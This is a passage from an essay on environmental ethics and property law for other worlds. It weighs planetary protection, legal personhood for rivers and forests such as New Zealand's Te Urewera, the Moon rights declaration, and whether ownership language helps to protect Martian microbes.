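| V | Returns to Earth | Any of these bodies | High for samples from Mars, Europa or Enceladus, which need strict containment |

A NASA standard limits Mars landers to 500,000 bacterial spores across all the hardware that lands. Engineers meet such limits by assembling spacecraft in clean rooms, wiping surfaces with alcohol and baking the parts that can withstand the heat, but they could not prepare an astronaut this way.

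The policy protects research much more than it protects Mars. COSPAR's stated reason for keeping other worlds clean is that contamination could ruin later investigations. Stoner notes that officials usually present the rules as good professional practice rather than as a moral duty, and thinks this understates the obligation. Officials have also assumed from the beginning that people will eventually land on Mars. The rules would do little to stop a mining company from sending sterile machines to strip a lifeless crater, although Rolston, Lee and Lindquist would all object.

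### Wilderness or construction site

Some writers go further and want to protect parts of space as wilderness. Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed "planetary parks", and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan follows Rolston in treating each world as a project of nature that people can only spoil. Likavčan thinks these proposals depend on a bad analogy, because a wilderness on Earth is a piece of land with a boundary, while planets constantly exchange material. For example, meteorites carry rock from Mars to the Earth. Samples from the asteroid Bennu contain fourteen of the twenty amino acids that life on Earth uses, and all five of the bases in DNA and RNA, so asteroids may have delivered some of the ingredients of life. Likavčan prefers to compare the solar system to a construction site, with people among the builders.

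One of Likavčan's two conclusions about contamination is that if nature contaminates planets, it is hard to explain why people must never do so. Sullivan answers that human interference violates a planet's value and natural exchanges don't, and Likavčan objects that this separates people from the rest of nature. But Sullivan can make the distinction without that separation, because people can choose what they do and natural processes can't. Landslides bury villages, for example, and nobody concludes that people may do so too.

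The other conclusion is that the line between native and foreign life may blur, because everything alive in the solar system may come from the same stock of chemicals. But shared ingredients don't imply shared ancestry. If life began separately on Earth and Mars from the same amino acids, spreading Earth's microbes on Mars could still destroy the Martian life or hide its separate origin.

Likavčan is more persuasive about what conservation involves. He doesn't reject conservation, but he argues that it is itself a kind of construction, since nature reserves on Earth stay wild because legislators draw their boundaries and officials enforce them. He would therefore replace a general ban on contamination with a judgement about the risks and benefits of each mission to each world, though he would keep strict containment for samples from Mars as a sensible way to manage risk. Someone would still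 have to decide what counts as a benefit. Likavčan thinks that making life more diverse could sometimes outweigh conservation, but Lee would not accept that as a reason to change Mars. If Likavčan is right about reserves, though, even people who agreed with Lee could keep Mars wild only by setting limits and enforcing them on everyone who arrived later.

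## Can land own itself, or be cared for without an owner?

People who kept Mars wild by enforcing limits on newcomers would be acting as its stewards. A medieval steward ran a lord's estate and reported to him. Modern writers on the environment usually keep the duty of care but leave out the lord, so it is less clear to whom their steward reports.

### Commodity and community

Aldo Leopold, whose land ethic Cockell adapted for microbes, wrote in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that "we abuse land because we regard it as a commodity belonging to us." He hoped that people would use it with love and respect once they saw it as "a community to which we belong". This resembles the home reading of Sagan's sentence, but it concerns human beings instead of Martians.

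Leopold's essay "The Land Ethic" opens with Odysseus, who returned from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope because he suspected them of misbehaving. The girls were property, so his society treated their fate as a matter of convenience rather than right and wrong. Leopold thought that people still treated land this way and that ethics could expand to include it, as it had expanded to include slaves. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the girls had lives of their own to lose, while it is disputed whether land has anything similar.

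Aldo Leopold wanted landowners to accept obligations beyond what was profitable, but he didn't want to abolish private land. He owned a worn-out farm in Wisconsin himself, and his evidence came from that state. In 1933, farmers who were losing their topsoil accepted free labour and machinery in return for five years of better practices, but afterwards they mostly kept only the practices that brought them a quick profit. In 1937 the state let farmers write their own rules for using land, and after almost a decade no county had written one. This is good evidence that self-interest was not enough to save the soil, but it doesn't show that a change of outlook would have worked better, because nobody had tried that on the same scale.

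In "Replacing Private Property: The Case for Stewardship" (1996), the legal scholars William Lucy and Catherine Mitchell argued that stewardship suits land better than private property. On their account, private property gives its holder wide rights to use a thing, transfer it and exclude others from it, mostly for the holder's own benefit. They argued that the usual justifications for such rights work badly for land, because it is scarce and everybody needs it. They also argued that the law restricts landholders so heavily, through planning controls for instance, that "private property" no longer describes their position well. A steward has some control over the land but must exercise it mainly for the benefit of other people, though stewards may sometimes consider their own interests.

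On Honoré's view, ownership can survive many restrictions, so Ada might still own Whiteacre under a hundred planning rules. An owner and a steward differ in who has to give reasons. Suppose Ada wants to plough up a meadow of rare orchids because she dislikes the colour. As an owner, she may do it unless a law forbids it, but as a steward she may do it only if it serves the people she holds the land for.

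Ripstein warns against treating property as a kind of stewardship, partly because having to give reasons for everything is a real loss to somebody with a garden. Nobody has a garden on Mars yet, so Lucy and Mitchell's proposal would cause less loss there than in England, where it would take something away from millions of people.

### To whom does a steward answer?

A medieval steward worked for the benefit of a lord, who could inspect the accounts and dismiss him. But the beneficiary and the supervisor do not have to be the same. An English charity that looks after old donkeys acts for the donkeys' benefit, and the Attorney General can take its trustees to court. Stewardship is therefore possible without an owner, but only if someone can check on the steward and act on what they find.

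Religious writers say that people are stewards of the Earth for God, and many secular writers say that they are stewards for future generations. Neither God nor people not yet born will take part in a hearing, so living people still have to check whether the stewards are caring for the Earth.

It is hard to say who the caretakers of Mars would be. Likavčan (2025), in *Conservationist and Constructivist Paradigms in Planetary Protection*, notes that UN, NASA and COSPAR documents use the phrase "planetary stewardship" mainly for keeping other worlds free of contamination. The space agencies that do this work answer to the governments whose missions they fly. The deep seabed has a more independent arrangement, at least on paper. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Nothing New on the Moon?* (2026), the legal researcher Camilla Haake explains that states control mining there through the International Seabed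 Authority and are meant to act as trustees for humankind. She adds that no other treaty based on the common heritage principle sets up anything similar.

### A lawsuit in a stream's name

The American law professor Christopher Stone proposed another way to hold people accountable in "Should Trees Have Standing?" (1972). Standing is the right to bring a case, which courts normally grant only to someone the alleged wrong has harmed or threatens to harm.

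Suppose a factory poisons a stream that runs through Whiteacre. Ada can sue, but only over her own loss. If she doesn't care about the stream, or the factory pays her not to sue, there is no case. If she does sue, the court weighs her loss against the factory's costs and ignores the harm to the fish. If she wins damages, she doesn't have to spend them on cleaning up the stream.

Stone wanted to change all three, so that the stream could sue in its own name, the court would count the damage to the stream itself, and the money would go towards repairing it. A guardian would bring the case, as in Hadley's scheme for wild animals, but Stone's guardian can represent something that isn't alive.

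Stone timed his article to coincide with a lawsuit by the Sierra Club, a conservation group that was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in the Californian mountains. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the club lacked standing because it had not shown that the resort would harm its members. Justice William Douglas dissented, citing Stone's article, and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue. According to Nautilus, the idea took a few decades to catch on, but people have since used it to protect forests, rivers, mountains and ocean waves.

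One objection is that a guardian can't know what a stream wants. Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water more reliably than a government lawyer could tell whether the United States wanted to appeal a case. Feinberg would answer that a lawn needs water only as a car needs oil. Stone can accept this, because a court can judge whether a car is damaged, and a guardian for a stream needs only a standard of damage that a court can apply. The lawn example doesn't show that a stream's condition matters for the stream's own sake, but lawmakers can treat it as if it did without settling that question.

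### A forest with its own title

Te Urewera is a large area of forested hills on New Zealand's North Island and the homeland of the Tūhoe, a Māori people. The Tūhoe never signed the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, but the Crown assumed authority over them and confiscated much of their land. In 1954 it made Te Urewera a national park.

The Tūhoe wanted Te Urewera back, but the government's policy was that conservation land, about a third of New Zealand, was not available for settling Māori claims. Hannah Reynecke's *The Braided River of Legal Personality* describes how negotiators agreed in 2009 that the Tūhoe would own the land for ten years, after which both sides would reconsider the arrangement. Just before the signing, the prime minister, John Key, withdrew the offer because he was worried about the politics and about public access. The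 Tūhoe told their negotiators not to settle without the land. The compromise, which Parliament enacted in the Te Urewera Act 2014, gave the land to neither side.

Section 11 makes Te Urewera a legal entity that has rights, powers and duties, as a company does. A board must exercise the rights and powers on its behalf and in its name.

Section 12 ends the Crown's ownership of the land and its status as a national park. It transfers the fee simple estate, the fullest form of land ownership in English-derived law, to Te Urewera.

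Strictly speaking, a legal person that Parliament created owns the hills and trees of Te Urewera, much as a company might own the building it takes its name from. The forest seems to own itself because, under section 7, "Te Urewera" can mean either the legal entity or the place. The two are not identical, since other sections let the entity gain or lose land and remain the same entity.

Section 13 forbids anyone to sell or mortgage the land, though the board may grant leases and rights of way. Under section 111, only an Act of Parliament can remove land from Te Urewera. The minister of conservation may propose such a law on the board's recommendation, but only for purposes such as adjusting a boundary, realigning a road or releasing land that has no value worth protecting. These limits restrain ministers more than they restrain Parliament, which can repeal its own laws. Bradshaw wanted American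 wild animals to hold title to land because they would then have a constitutional right to compensation. New Zealand has no constitution that overrides its Parliament, so the forest's title depends on continued political support.

Sections 16 to 36 set up the board. It began with eight members, four chosen by the Tūhoe's trustees and four by ministers. Since 2017 it has had nine, six chosen by the Tūhoe and three by the minister. Before taking office, members must declare that they will not pursue their own interests at the expense of Te Urewera's. Whoever appointed a member can remove that member at any time.

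The board must try to reach its most important decisions unanimously or, failing that, without a recorded dissent. If that fails too, the chair, who must be one of the Tūhoe's appointees, can call a vote. A proposal then needs the support of 80 per cent of the members voting, including at least two of the minister's appointees. The Tūhoe appoint six of the nine members and the minister appoints three. When all nine vote, 80 per cent means eight votes, so any two members can block a proposal. The requirement for two of the minister's appointees makes a difference only when some members are absent. Without it, six Tūhoe appointees could outvote the only government appointee present.

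The board, as steward, is accountable to others. The trustees and the minister can replace its members, official information and public audit laws apply to it, and the Act required an independent review after five years. But people control all of these checks. If the board neglected the forest, the forest could not dismiss it, and the board would be the body with the right to complain on the forest's behalf.

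### Has ownership gone?

In *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, Ruru (2014) called the Act "legally revolutionary" and a win for both sides. She is a Māori law professor who had argued for years that New Zealand should change how it owns and manages its national parks. She also quoted Pita Sharples, then minister of Māori affairs, who told Parliament that the settlement was "a profound alternative to the human presumption of sovereignty over the natural world".

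In Cohen's terms, that claims too much. The title changed, but human sovereignty over Te Urewera continues, because Parliament made the rules for the place, can change them and enforces them through its courts. The Act divides up some of the incidents on Honoré's list as follows.

| Incident | Who has it in Te Urewera |
|---|---|
| Right to possess | The public may enter freely, subject to conditions; the board controls access to specially protected areas |
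| Right to use | Anyone may visit for recreation, culture or education if they make no gain from it; farming, hunting and taking plants need the board's permit |
| Right to manage | The board approves the management plan; the Tūhoe trust and the Department of Conservation run the place day to day; the minister must approve bylaws |
| Right to the income | The board, which must spend it on the purposes of the Act |
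| Right to the capital | Nobody may sell the land; the Crown keeps its rights to minerals under it |
| Liability | The board, except that the Crown must deal with contamination from its own time as owner |

The New Zealand legal scholar Katherine Sanders examined this arrangement in a 2018 article and concluded that "symbolically ownership disappears but practically it persists", a line Reynecke quotes approvingly. Sanders argues that the Act separates the incidents of ownership and redistributes them among people, so its main effect is to regulate relations between the Tūhoe and the Crown. She draws on the American jurist Bryant Smith, who wrote in 1928 that the purpose of legal personality, even for a ship or an idol, is to regulate human conduct.

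She is right about what the Act does. But on Cohen's account all property is a relation between people with respect to a thing, so the same is true of Ada's title to Whiteacre. A law can protect a forest only by telling people what to do. The board seems to accept this. Its 2017 management plan, *Te Kawa o Te Urewera*, explicitly sets out to manage people for the benefit of the land rather than to manage the land. So the Act may still help the forest even though it works on people. How much it helps depends on details such as how strict the permits are.

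Reynecke complains more specifically that the Crown kept control. The minister approves bylaws and appoints members who can block decisions, and a company with a permit under the Crown Minerals Act doesn't need a separate permit from the board. Ruru also notes that mining remains possible. But the evidence on mining is mixed. The Act puts Te Urewera in the class of Crown land with the tightest limits on mining, and Reynecke thinks that in theory only small, non-invasive prospecting could happen there. Section 64 also gives the board the minister's role in deciding on miners' access. Her point about the voting rules is stronger, although the Tūhoe have the same power to block. A veto favours whoever is content with things as they are, and the Tūhoe have more reason to want change after a century and a half of losing land.

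The Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, is a better case for Reynecke. The Act that made it one recognises the river, called Te Awa Tupua, as an "indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. The only property the river received was the Crown's share of the riverbed, which did not include the water, the banks, the fish or any private land. Two people, one chosen by the Crown and one by the iwi (tribes) of the river, speak for it. They can exercise public powers over the river only if another authority delegates those powers to them, and when Reynecke wrote, none had. Decision-makers under 25 other laws must "recognise and provide for" the river's status, but they still make the decisions.

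She compares the Whanganui River with the Waikato River, which is not a legal person. A 2010 Act set up an authority for the Waikato with five members from the iwi and five from the Crown. Its strategy for the river overrides conflicting national policy statements, and every local council along the river has to amend its plans to match the strategy. People who care about a river's condition, or about Māori authority over it, would do better with the Waikato law than with the Whanganui one. This is strong evidence that powers and procedures matter more than personhood, though the comparison covers only two rivers, and personhood may change attitudes in ways that comparing statutes can't measure.

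### Land as kin

Many Indigenous accounts of land do not start from ownership. Section 3 of the Te Urewera Act, written with the Tūhoe, describes the land as "their place of origin and return, their homeland", with its own mana (spiritual authority) and mauri (life force). The Tūhoe are its tangata whenua (people of the land) and its kaitiaki, often translated as "guardians". The law for the Waikato River describes it as a tupuna (ancestor). The 2017 Act includes a saying of the Whanganui people, "Ko au te Awa, ko te Awa ko au" (I am the River and the River is me).

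Someone who thinks of a river as an ancestor has duties to it, as people do to their families, and may also have a special role in decisions about it, neither of which requires owning it. Leopold's idea of belonging to the land is similar, but he asked his readers to adopt a new outlook, while the Tūhoe were describing a relationship with a particular place that their ancestors had kept up for centuries.

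The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu compared the Te Urewera Act with Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which gives rights to nature, in a 2020 article. He argued that legal personhood is a Western legal device that Māori negotiators found useful, not a translation of Māori thought. The history of the settlement supports him, because the Tūhoe asked for their land back and got personhood as a compromise. Reynecke agrees that personhood is Western in origin but still sees value in it, since it gives the Māori view some recognition in a legal system that had ignored it.

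*Indigenous knowledges and kinship as a model for our future in outer space* (2024) treats the planets and the Moon as "relations or kin". It starts from the view, common to many Indigenous nations, that "nature is animate and has rights", and that people who take from nature should give something back, as if under a treaty. It concludes that people who operate in space should behave like good guests and support the places they visit.

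Hospitality is a helpful idea for a crew landing on Mars, because a guest has permission to be somewhere without any claim to own it. What a guest could give back to the Moon is harder to say. On Earth, people can replant a forest or return water to a river, and they know from generations of experience what helps, but nobody has that experience with the lunar surface. The Tūhoe's standing as kaitiaki also rests on their continuous occupation of the land (ahikāroa, "long-burning fires"), and nobody has lived on Mars.

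### Rights for the Moon

In 2020 Thomas Gooch, a landscape architect in Melbourne, held public forums on people's relationship with the Moon. The forums led to the Declaration of the Rights of the Moon, which Gooch wrote with a writer, two advocates of rights for nature and the space archaeologist Alice Gorman. They published it in February 2021. The Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights, one of the organisations involved, introduces the project in its *Declaration of the Rights of the Moon* by asking whether the Moon belongs to whoever landed first, to companies that want to profit from it, or "to itself".

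The drafters answer by calling the Moon "a sovereign natural entity in its own right", which nobody on Earth may own. They list five rights:

1. to exist and continue its "vital cycles" without alteration, harm or pollution by people;
2. to maintain its ecological integrity;
3. to count as an intelligent, intact lunar ecosystem "beyond current human comprehension";
4. to keep up its own relationship with life on Earth;
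5. to remain free of war.

The Moon makes no laws, so "sovereign" here means roughly "protected from other people's rule," as it did for Donaldson and Kymlicka's reef.

The declaration binds nobody. Scott Pace, a space policy expert who worked on President Trump's 2020 order on space resources, told the magazine Eos in 2021 that it had no legal foundation. The Whanganui River has rights because New Zealand's government, which is sovereign there, granted them. Under the Outer Space Treaty no government is sovereign over the Moon, so no country can grant it rights alone, but countries can create legal persons together. The treaty that set up the International Seabed Authority gave it legal personality, although no country is sovereign over the deep seabed. A treaty could likewise make the Moon a legal person if enough states wanted one, but there's little sign that they do. Haake found almost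 no discussion of the idea in the five years after the declaration, and expects that states won't consider such rights.

Pace also objects that rights belong to human persons and that the drafters are inventing "rock rights". The objection is wrong about law, since companies have rights, but as a moral claim it is close to Feinberg's view. It also raises a practical difficulty for a guardian of the Moon. A guardian can point to yellow grass on Stone's lawn or dead fish in a river. But meteorites have been making craters on the Moon for billions of years, and nobody thinks the newest one left it worse off. If a mining company digs a hole of the same size, the guardian can't point to any injury that the meteorite didn't also cause. The drafters deal with this by prohibiting only what "human beings" do. That makes the first right a rule about people's conduct, like Stoner's principle of treading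 lightly in a wilderness, and it would work equally well without mentioning the Moon's rights.

Salvo's *Now, It's the "Rights of the Moon"* objects that the declaration would make exploration, mining and settlement illegal. The first right might do that if read literally, but Gorman doesn't read it that way. She holds a senior position in a group linked to the Moon Village Association, which wants a permanent human presence on the Moon, and she accepts that building and mining will do some damage. She wants a standard for judging whether companies and countries have respected the Moon's own processes. She mentions the ice in polar craters that have been in shadow for two billion years. But a standard that permits some damage needs a rule about how much, and the drafters don't offer one.

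### Guardians for microbes

In 2025 an astrobiologist, an earth scientist and a legal scholar from the United Kingdom proposed in the journal *Space Policy* that guardians represent extraterrestrial life when people plan space missions. They would also apply existing environmental treaties, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity, to those missions. *Nautilus* reports that they want to protect ecosystems as well as organisms. They follow Stone, whose favourite example was a river, which hosts life although its water isn't alive. A guardian can make a stronger case for a river with fish in it, and the same would be true of a Martian brine that contained life.

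The three scholars argue that having legal rights "need not depend on intelligence or agency", but requires a community able and willing to recognise that something matters. This fairly describes how companies, ships and rivers became legal persons. Like Bradshaw's trusts, their account leaves open whether people *ought* to recognise the microbes, so the moral argument must come from elsewhere, such as Cockell's view of microbial communities.

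Courts can already appoint somebody to represent people who may never exist, such as future grandchildren included in a family trust. A guardian for a Martian crater could likewise argue for a cleaner drill or a different landing site before anyone knew whether the crater's brine had life in it. The argument would be most useful at that stage, since contamination might be impossible to undo.

The *Space Policy* proposal would give microbes a voice in mission planning. If it gives them nothing more, their guardian will be in the same position as the two people who speak for New Zealand's Whanganui River, whom other authorities must hear but may overrule. A guardian with more power would need a budget, a right to see mission plans and some ability to delay a launch. Since no government controls Mars, the easiest place to begin would be with national licensing. The Outer Space Treaty already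 makes a country responsible for what its companies do in space, so it could refuse to license their missions until a guardian had reviewed them. However, companies could then move to countries that had no guardian.

### Do more rights make each one worth less?

The American writer Wesley Smith attacks the proposal to give rights to planets and microbes in *"Rights" for Planets and Space Microbes* (National Review, 2025). If trees, animals, geological features and waves all have rights, he writes, the principle that protects human liberty becomes "as worthless as currency during a wild inflation". He suspects that the proposal's real purpose is to discourage investment and keep people on Earth, though the scholars who made it ask people only to think before the next giant leap.

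The comparison between granting new rights and printing money doesn't work as it stands. Printing banknotes lowers the value of each one because they are interchangeable and buy the same goods, but rights aren't interchangeable. A person's right not to be tortured is no weaker because a forest in New Zealand holds title to its land. Companies have had legal rights for centuries without making human rights worthless.

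Smith could make a better argument from the conflict between claims. Every new claim puts a duty on somebody, so each new rights-holder leaves people a little less free, and judges who must balance more claims will sometimes decide against a person. This does happen, but the problem comes from particular rights, and lawmakers can limit it when they write those rights. Stone never thought that trees should have the same rights as people. In Te Urewera, nobody needs permission to do what is necessary to save human life or health, and the Act requires the board to grant permanent rights of way for a hydroelectric power station. Smith also fears that a stronger Indigenous voice in space policy would impose "pre-industrial sensibilities" on modern development, but the Tūhoe agreed to a settlement that kept the power station running.

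Erin O'Donnell, a water law expert at the University of Melbourne, told Eos that some rivers can now sue, sign contracts and own property, but that none has a right to water. Relying on legal rights can also make disputes more hostile and weaken local support for a river, because people assume that something with rights can look after itself. On Mars, a crew might likewise clean its drill less carefully if it thought that protecting the microbes was the guardian's job.

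## What does ownership language distort, and what does it get right?

Critics of ownership language worry that it changes how people think and act, much as a crew might clean its drill less carefully because the microbes had a legal guardian. They think that people who ask who owns Mars will misdescribe what is wrong with destroying a living world, protect it according to who arrived first, treat unowned things as free to take, and give microbes powers they can't use. Defenders of ownership can answer each charge at least in part, and can point out that an owner's claim is firmer than many other kinds of protection.

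### Theft and destruction

A thief takes a thing from its owner, but the thing still exists, so the thief can give it back. If settlers killed everything alive on Mars, they would have nothing to give back and nobody to give it to. A description of a wrong should identify what makes the act wrong, and "taking what belongs to the Martians" seems to identify the less important part of this one.

Suppose one expedition moves every Martian microbe, unharmed, to an identical planet and keeps Mars for itself, while another kills every microbe and flies home without claiming any land. Only the first has taken the planet from its inhabitants, yet nearly everyone would think the second did something far worse.

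Property lawyers can reply that they have never treated theft as the only wrong, or as the worst. Strahilevitz's *The Right To Destroy* (2005) cites William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought arson "much more pernicious to the public than simple theft" because theft only transfers a thing to someone else, whereas fire destroys it. The vocabulary of property therefore has room for destruction, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with destruction when no owner complains. Blackstone also held that people who set fire to their own houses committed no felony if nobody else's burned, and by that reasoning a company that owned all of Mars could sterilise it.

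In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) calls it aggression to seize distant resources that another intelligent species controls. For simpler life, he asks the separate question of whether humanity's descendants would have any moral right to supplant or destroy an alien biosphere, and he allows that the necessity of survival might justify it. This distinction seems sensible, since losing control of a place is a serious wrong only to beings who can control one.

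### Who came first

Some proposals for Mars do depend on who arrives first. In *Efficient Allocation of Real Property Rights on the Planet Mars* (2008), the lawyer David Collins proposes a form of first possession in which people would gain a limited area by landing there.

Critics object that what people owe to a living thing shouldn't depend on who occupied a place first. Suppose a crew lands on a Mars that seems sterile and claims a crater. Ten years later, microbes from deep in the rock seep up into the crater's ice. If first occupation is what counts, the microbes are intruders. But they are just as rare and as easy to kill as if they had reached the ice before the crew landed.

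The best reply is that ownership doesn't have to depend on who came first. Hadley bases animals' property on need, and Kianpour would settle a dispute over a bay by asking whose life depends on it more. Priority can still be useful between claimants who are otherwise alike. If two crews need the same ice equally, the date of arrival is easy to check and can help them avoid a fight.

Being there first can also matter because of what came with it. *Indigenous rights, peoples, and space exploration* (Neilson and Ćirković 2021), a submission to the Canadian Space Agency, quotes a Canadian chief justice on why Aboriginal rights exist. When Europeans arrived, the judge wrote, Aboriginal peoples "were already here", living in communities on the land and taking part in distinctive cultures, as they had for centuries. Their early arrival mattered because they had made a life there. Microbes that had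 spent a billion years in one brine might similarly be unable to live anywhere else. Their dependence on the brine would be a good reason to leave it alone, and just as good a reason if something else had lived there before them.

### Nobody's land

If taking is wrong only when the thing has an owner, then people may take whatever has none. European states reasoned this way when they treated inhabited countries as *terra nullius*. Neilson and Elena Ćirković argue that people who call space "empty" are repeating this idea, which has always harmed other living things as well as people. In what became Canada, they write, it harmed bison, wolves, cod, salmon and the great auk, a flightless seabird that hunters wiped out in the nineteenth century. In *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020) likewise urge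 planetary scientists to reject the claim that Mars is empty, and not to decide whether any life there matters by whether it is intelligent.

A thing that nobody owns isn't necessarily free to take, and a defender of ownership doesn't have to say it is. If nobody owns a thing, it follows only that nobody has an owner's claim to it, and people may have other duties concerning it. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, for example, no state owns the Moon and no state may appropriate it. Neilson and Elena Ćirković draw the opposite conclusion about the Whanganui River, arguing that it belonged to no one and therefore has rights of its own. That doesn't follow either, because a river could have neither an owner nor rights.

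An economist might add that the auk died out because nobody owned it. No hunter could stop the others, so no hunter gained by sparing a bird. This argument often holds for animals that people can sell, but ownership would do little to protect a Martian microbe, because an owner motivated by profit has no reason to spare something that nobody will buy.

So the charge identifies a common bad habit of thought more than a fault in the idea of ownership. Milligan noticed that people who want to keep companies off the Moon claim that humanity owns it. The habit may be why they so often say this when they could say that nobody may own it.

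### Powers that microbes can't use

If microbes owned Mars outright, a guardian would hold an owner's powers on their behalf. The guardian could sell a crater, waive the microbes' claim against drilling, or sterilise the planet in their name. Giving a guardian such powers would be a poor way to protect beings that can never object.

Lawmakers can grant an entitlement without the power to sell it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) gave lawyers a standard vocabulary for this in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. An entitlement is inalienable if the law forbids its transfer even between a willing seller and a willing buyer. Citizens can't sell their votes, and the board of Te Urewera can't sell the forest.

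American law has also become less permissive about owners destroying their property. The 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, a standard reference, defined an owner as someone entitled to do as they please with a thing, "even to spoil or destroy it", but the 1999 edition left this out. Strahilevitz finds that courts now often stop owners from destroying valuable things, and that two leading property scholars, Joseph Sax and Edward McCaffery, want even tighter limits. Sax would treat the owner of an important painting as its steward. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) lists rules that obstruct Americans who want to demolish a building, including arson laws, zoning, historic preservation rules and private deed restrictions.

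Strahilevitz defends a limited right to destroy. Writers may take more risks if they know that someone will burn their unfinished drafts, and other people destroy things to protect their privacy or to make a point. These reasons don't apply to Mars, because nobody created the planet and its microbes have no interest in privacy or expression. Strahilevitz also points out that destroying a durable thing, unlike selling it, always affects later generations.

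Owners can have duties as well as rights. The Cornell law professor Gregory Alexander (2009) argues in *The Social-Obligation Norm in American Property Law* that American law already recognises such duties, though courts apply them only occasionally and rarely say so. He reasons that people can live well only with the support of a community, so owners owe something towards what makes that support possible. Wetlands, for example, filter water and shelter wildlife. When a state forbids owners to fill one in, they often demand compensation for losing the right to build. Alexander replies that they are assuming they had a right to destroy the wetland, which is the point in dispute. If the community's health depends on the wetland, he thinks its owners must preserve it without compensation. The property scholars Eric Claeys, Jedediah Purdy and Henry Smith criticised the theory, and Alexander published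 a reply.

Alexander argues convincingly that ownership carries duties, but on his account owners owe those duties to other people. The owner of a forest that contributed nothing to human flourishing would have no such duty, and a Martian brine contributes very little. A company that owned the brine could therefore meet its duties and still kill everything in it.

It is also unclear how much lawmakers can remove from ownership before the word stops being helpful. Honoré thought that a general duty to conserve things in the public interest would perhaps be "inconsistent with the liberal idea of ownership". Alexander wants to abandon the bundle metaphor. In a case about a ban on selling eagle parts, the Supreme Court reasoned that an owner who loses one strand of a bundle hasn't lost the property. Alexander says that one could just as easily argue the reverse, so the metaphor can't settle the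 question. Smith and Merrill (2007), in *The Morality of Property*, dislike the metaphor because they think property works only if its duties are simple enough for everyone to understand, which is impossible if judges and legislators keep adding and removing strands.

If lawmakers removed sale, waiver, destruction, rent and debt from the microbes' ownership of Mars, the microbes would have little left except a claim that others stay off and an immunity against losing that claim. This status is coherent and gives them more than a claim against harm, but lawmakers could also create it by designating Mars a reserve.

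### A claim that doesn't yield

The part that remains has an advantage. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish between a property rule, which requires anyone who wants a thing to get the holder's consent, and a liability rule, which lets them take it without consent and pay damages. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that economists sometimes prefer liability rules because the people who value a thing most can still get it when bargaining would cost too much. Under a liability rule on Mars, a company that expected a trillion dollars from a crater could melt the ice and pay whatever a court thought the microbes were worth.

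Alexander discusses a Wisconsin case that shows the contrast. Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home, and the easiest route lay across a snow-covered field belonging to Lois and Harvey Jacque. They refused permission, but the company ploughed a path across the field even though it had another way in. A jury awarded the Jacques one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and in 1997 the state's supreme court upheld the award, even though the company probably saved more money than the Jacques lost.

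A firm rule of this kind is easier to follow. In *The Morality of Property*, Smith and Merrill argue that weighing costs and benefits case by case is too demanding and error-prone to support a system that everybody has to respect. On Mars, the people doing the weighing would also usually be the ones who stood to profit.

Ownership prevailed over a delivery company's convenience, but it can partly give way to the needs of people who have nowhere else to live. Alexander also describes a South African case in which some 400 people from an informal settlement moved onto a farm they thought the city owned. The farm was private, and the number of people living there eventually grew to 40,000. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the state had failed both the owner and the occupiers by not giving the occupiers anywhere else to live. The court let them stay until the state found them other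 land, and ordered the state to compensate the owner.

Alexander approves of the Wisconsin verdict because people need to feel secure at home to live well with others. Microbes have no such need, so the case shows how firm an owner's claim can be, but not that microbes should have one.

### Four worlds

Suppose a company wants to mine and settle a whole region of another world, changing it permanently, and nobody's survival depends on the project. The table shows whether each account would allow this on four different worlds.

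| World | Ownership | Rights | Intrinsic value | Stewardship | Same verdict, different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lifeless moon | Yes, because only other people can have claims there | Yes, because nothing there has interests | Yes on an ordinary plain, perhaps not at a unique site | Yes, if the company leaves enough for later people | All four allow mining on an ordinary plain |
| Mars with microbes | Yes on most theories, because microbes make no choices and may have no interests; no if a treaty gives them title | Yes for Feinberg, because microbes want nothing; no for McKay | No, because the lineage is irreplaceable | No, at least until people know what they would lose | McKay, defenders of intrinsic value and stewards all refuse |
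| Sentient animals but no persons | No, wherever the animals need the land | No, if it would harm or displace them | No, because it would break up a unique living community | No, because it would damage what the stewards look after | All four refuse on inhabited land |
| Life might arise in a billion years | Yes, because nobody is there to own anything | Yes, because nobody exists to hold a right | Disputed | It depends whether stewards must care for life that may never exist | Ownership and rights both allow it |

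People who agree about one mine may disagree about another if their reasons differ. *First Things*, an American religious magazine, published *No to “Mars Rights,” Yes to Human Duties in Space*, which agrees with the science writer Ronald Bailey that "dead planets and moons are not intrinsically valuable". *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes a "planetocentric" ethic that would preserve worlds in proportion to their uniqueness. Both views would allow a mine on an ordinary plain, but only the planetocentric view would give the company a reason to spare a landform for its own sake if nobody had seen one like it anywhere else. A steward might also care about how long the damage would last. Neilson and Elena Ćirković say that the Earth could recover from most mining, given enough time, but that the Moon probably never would, because it lacks the Earth's active processes.

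Tavares and colleagues doubt that the company could satisfy everybody by landing on Mars far from the microbes. They cite preliminary models in which even slight contamination at any one site spreads around the whole planet.

New discoveries could also change some of the verdicts. Reason reports McKay's argument that life that arose independently on Mars might teach people so much that the knowledge would be worth more than settlements there. But finding such life so close to Earth would suggest that life is common, and Bailey thinks this would weaken the case for saving Martian microbes. He is right if their value depends on rarity, but not if they have a right to exist however common they are.

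*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016) considers a harder case, sending Earth's microbes to planets that won't stay habitable long enough for native life to become complex. Earth's microbes might destroy much of the native life, but because they are already further evolved, they might produce complex creatures in the time left. Someone who wants the universe to have as much rich and varied life as possible could support the replacement. A firm claim on behalf of the native microbes would rule it out, whether people called that claim ownership or a right.

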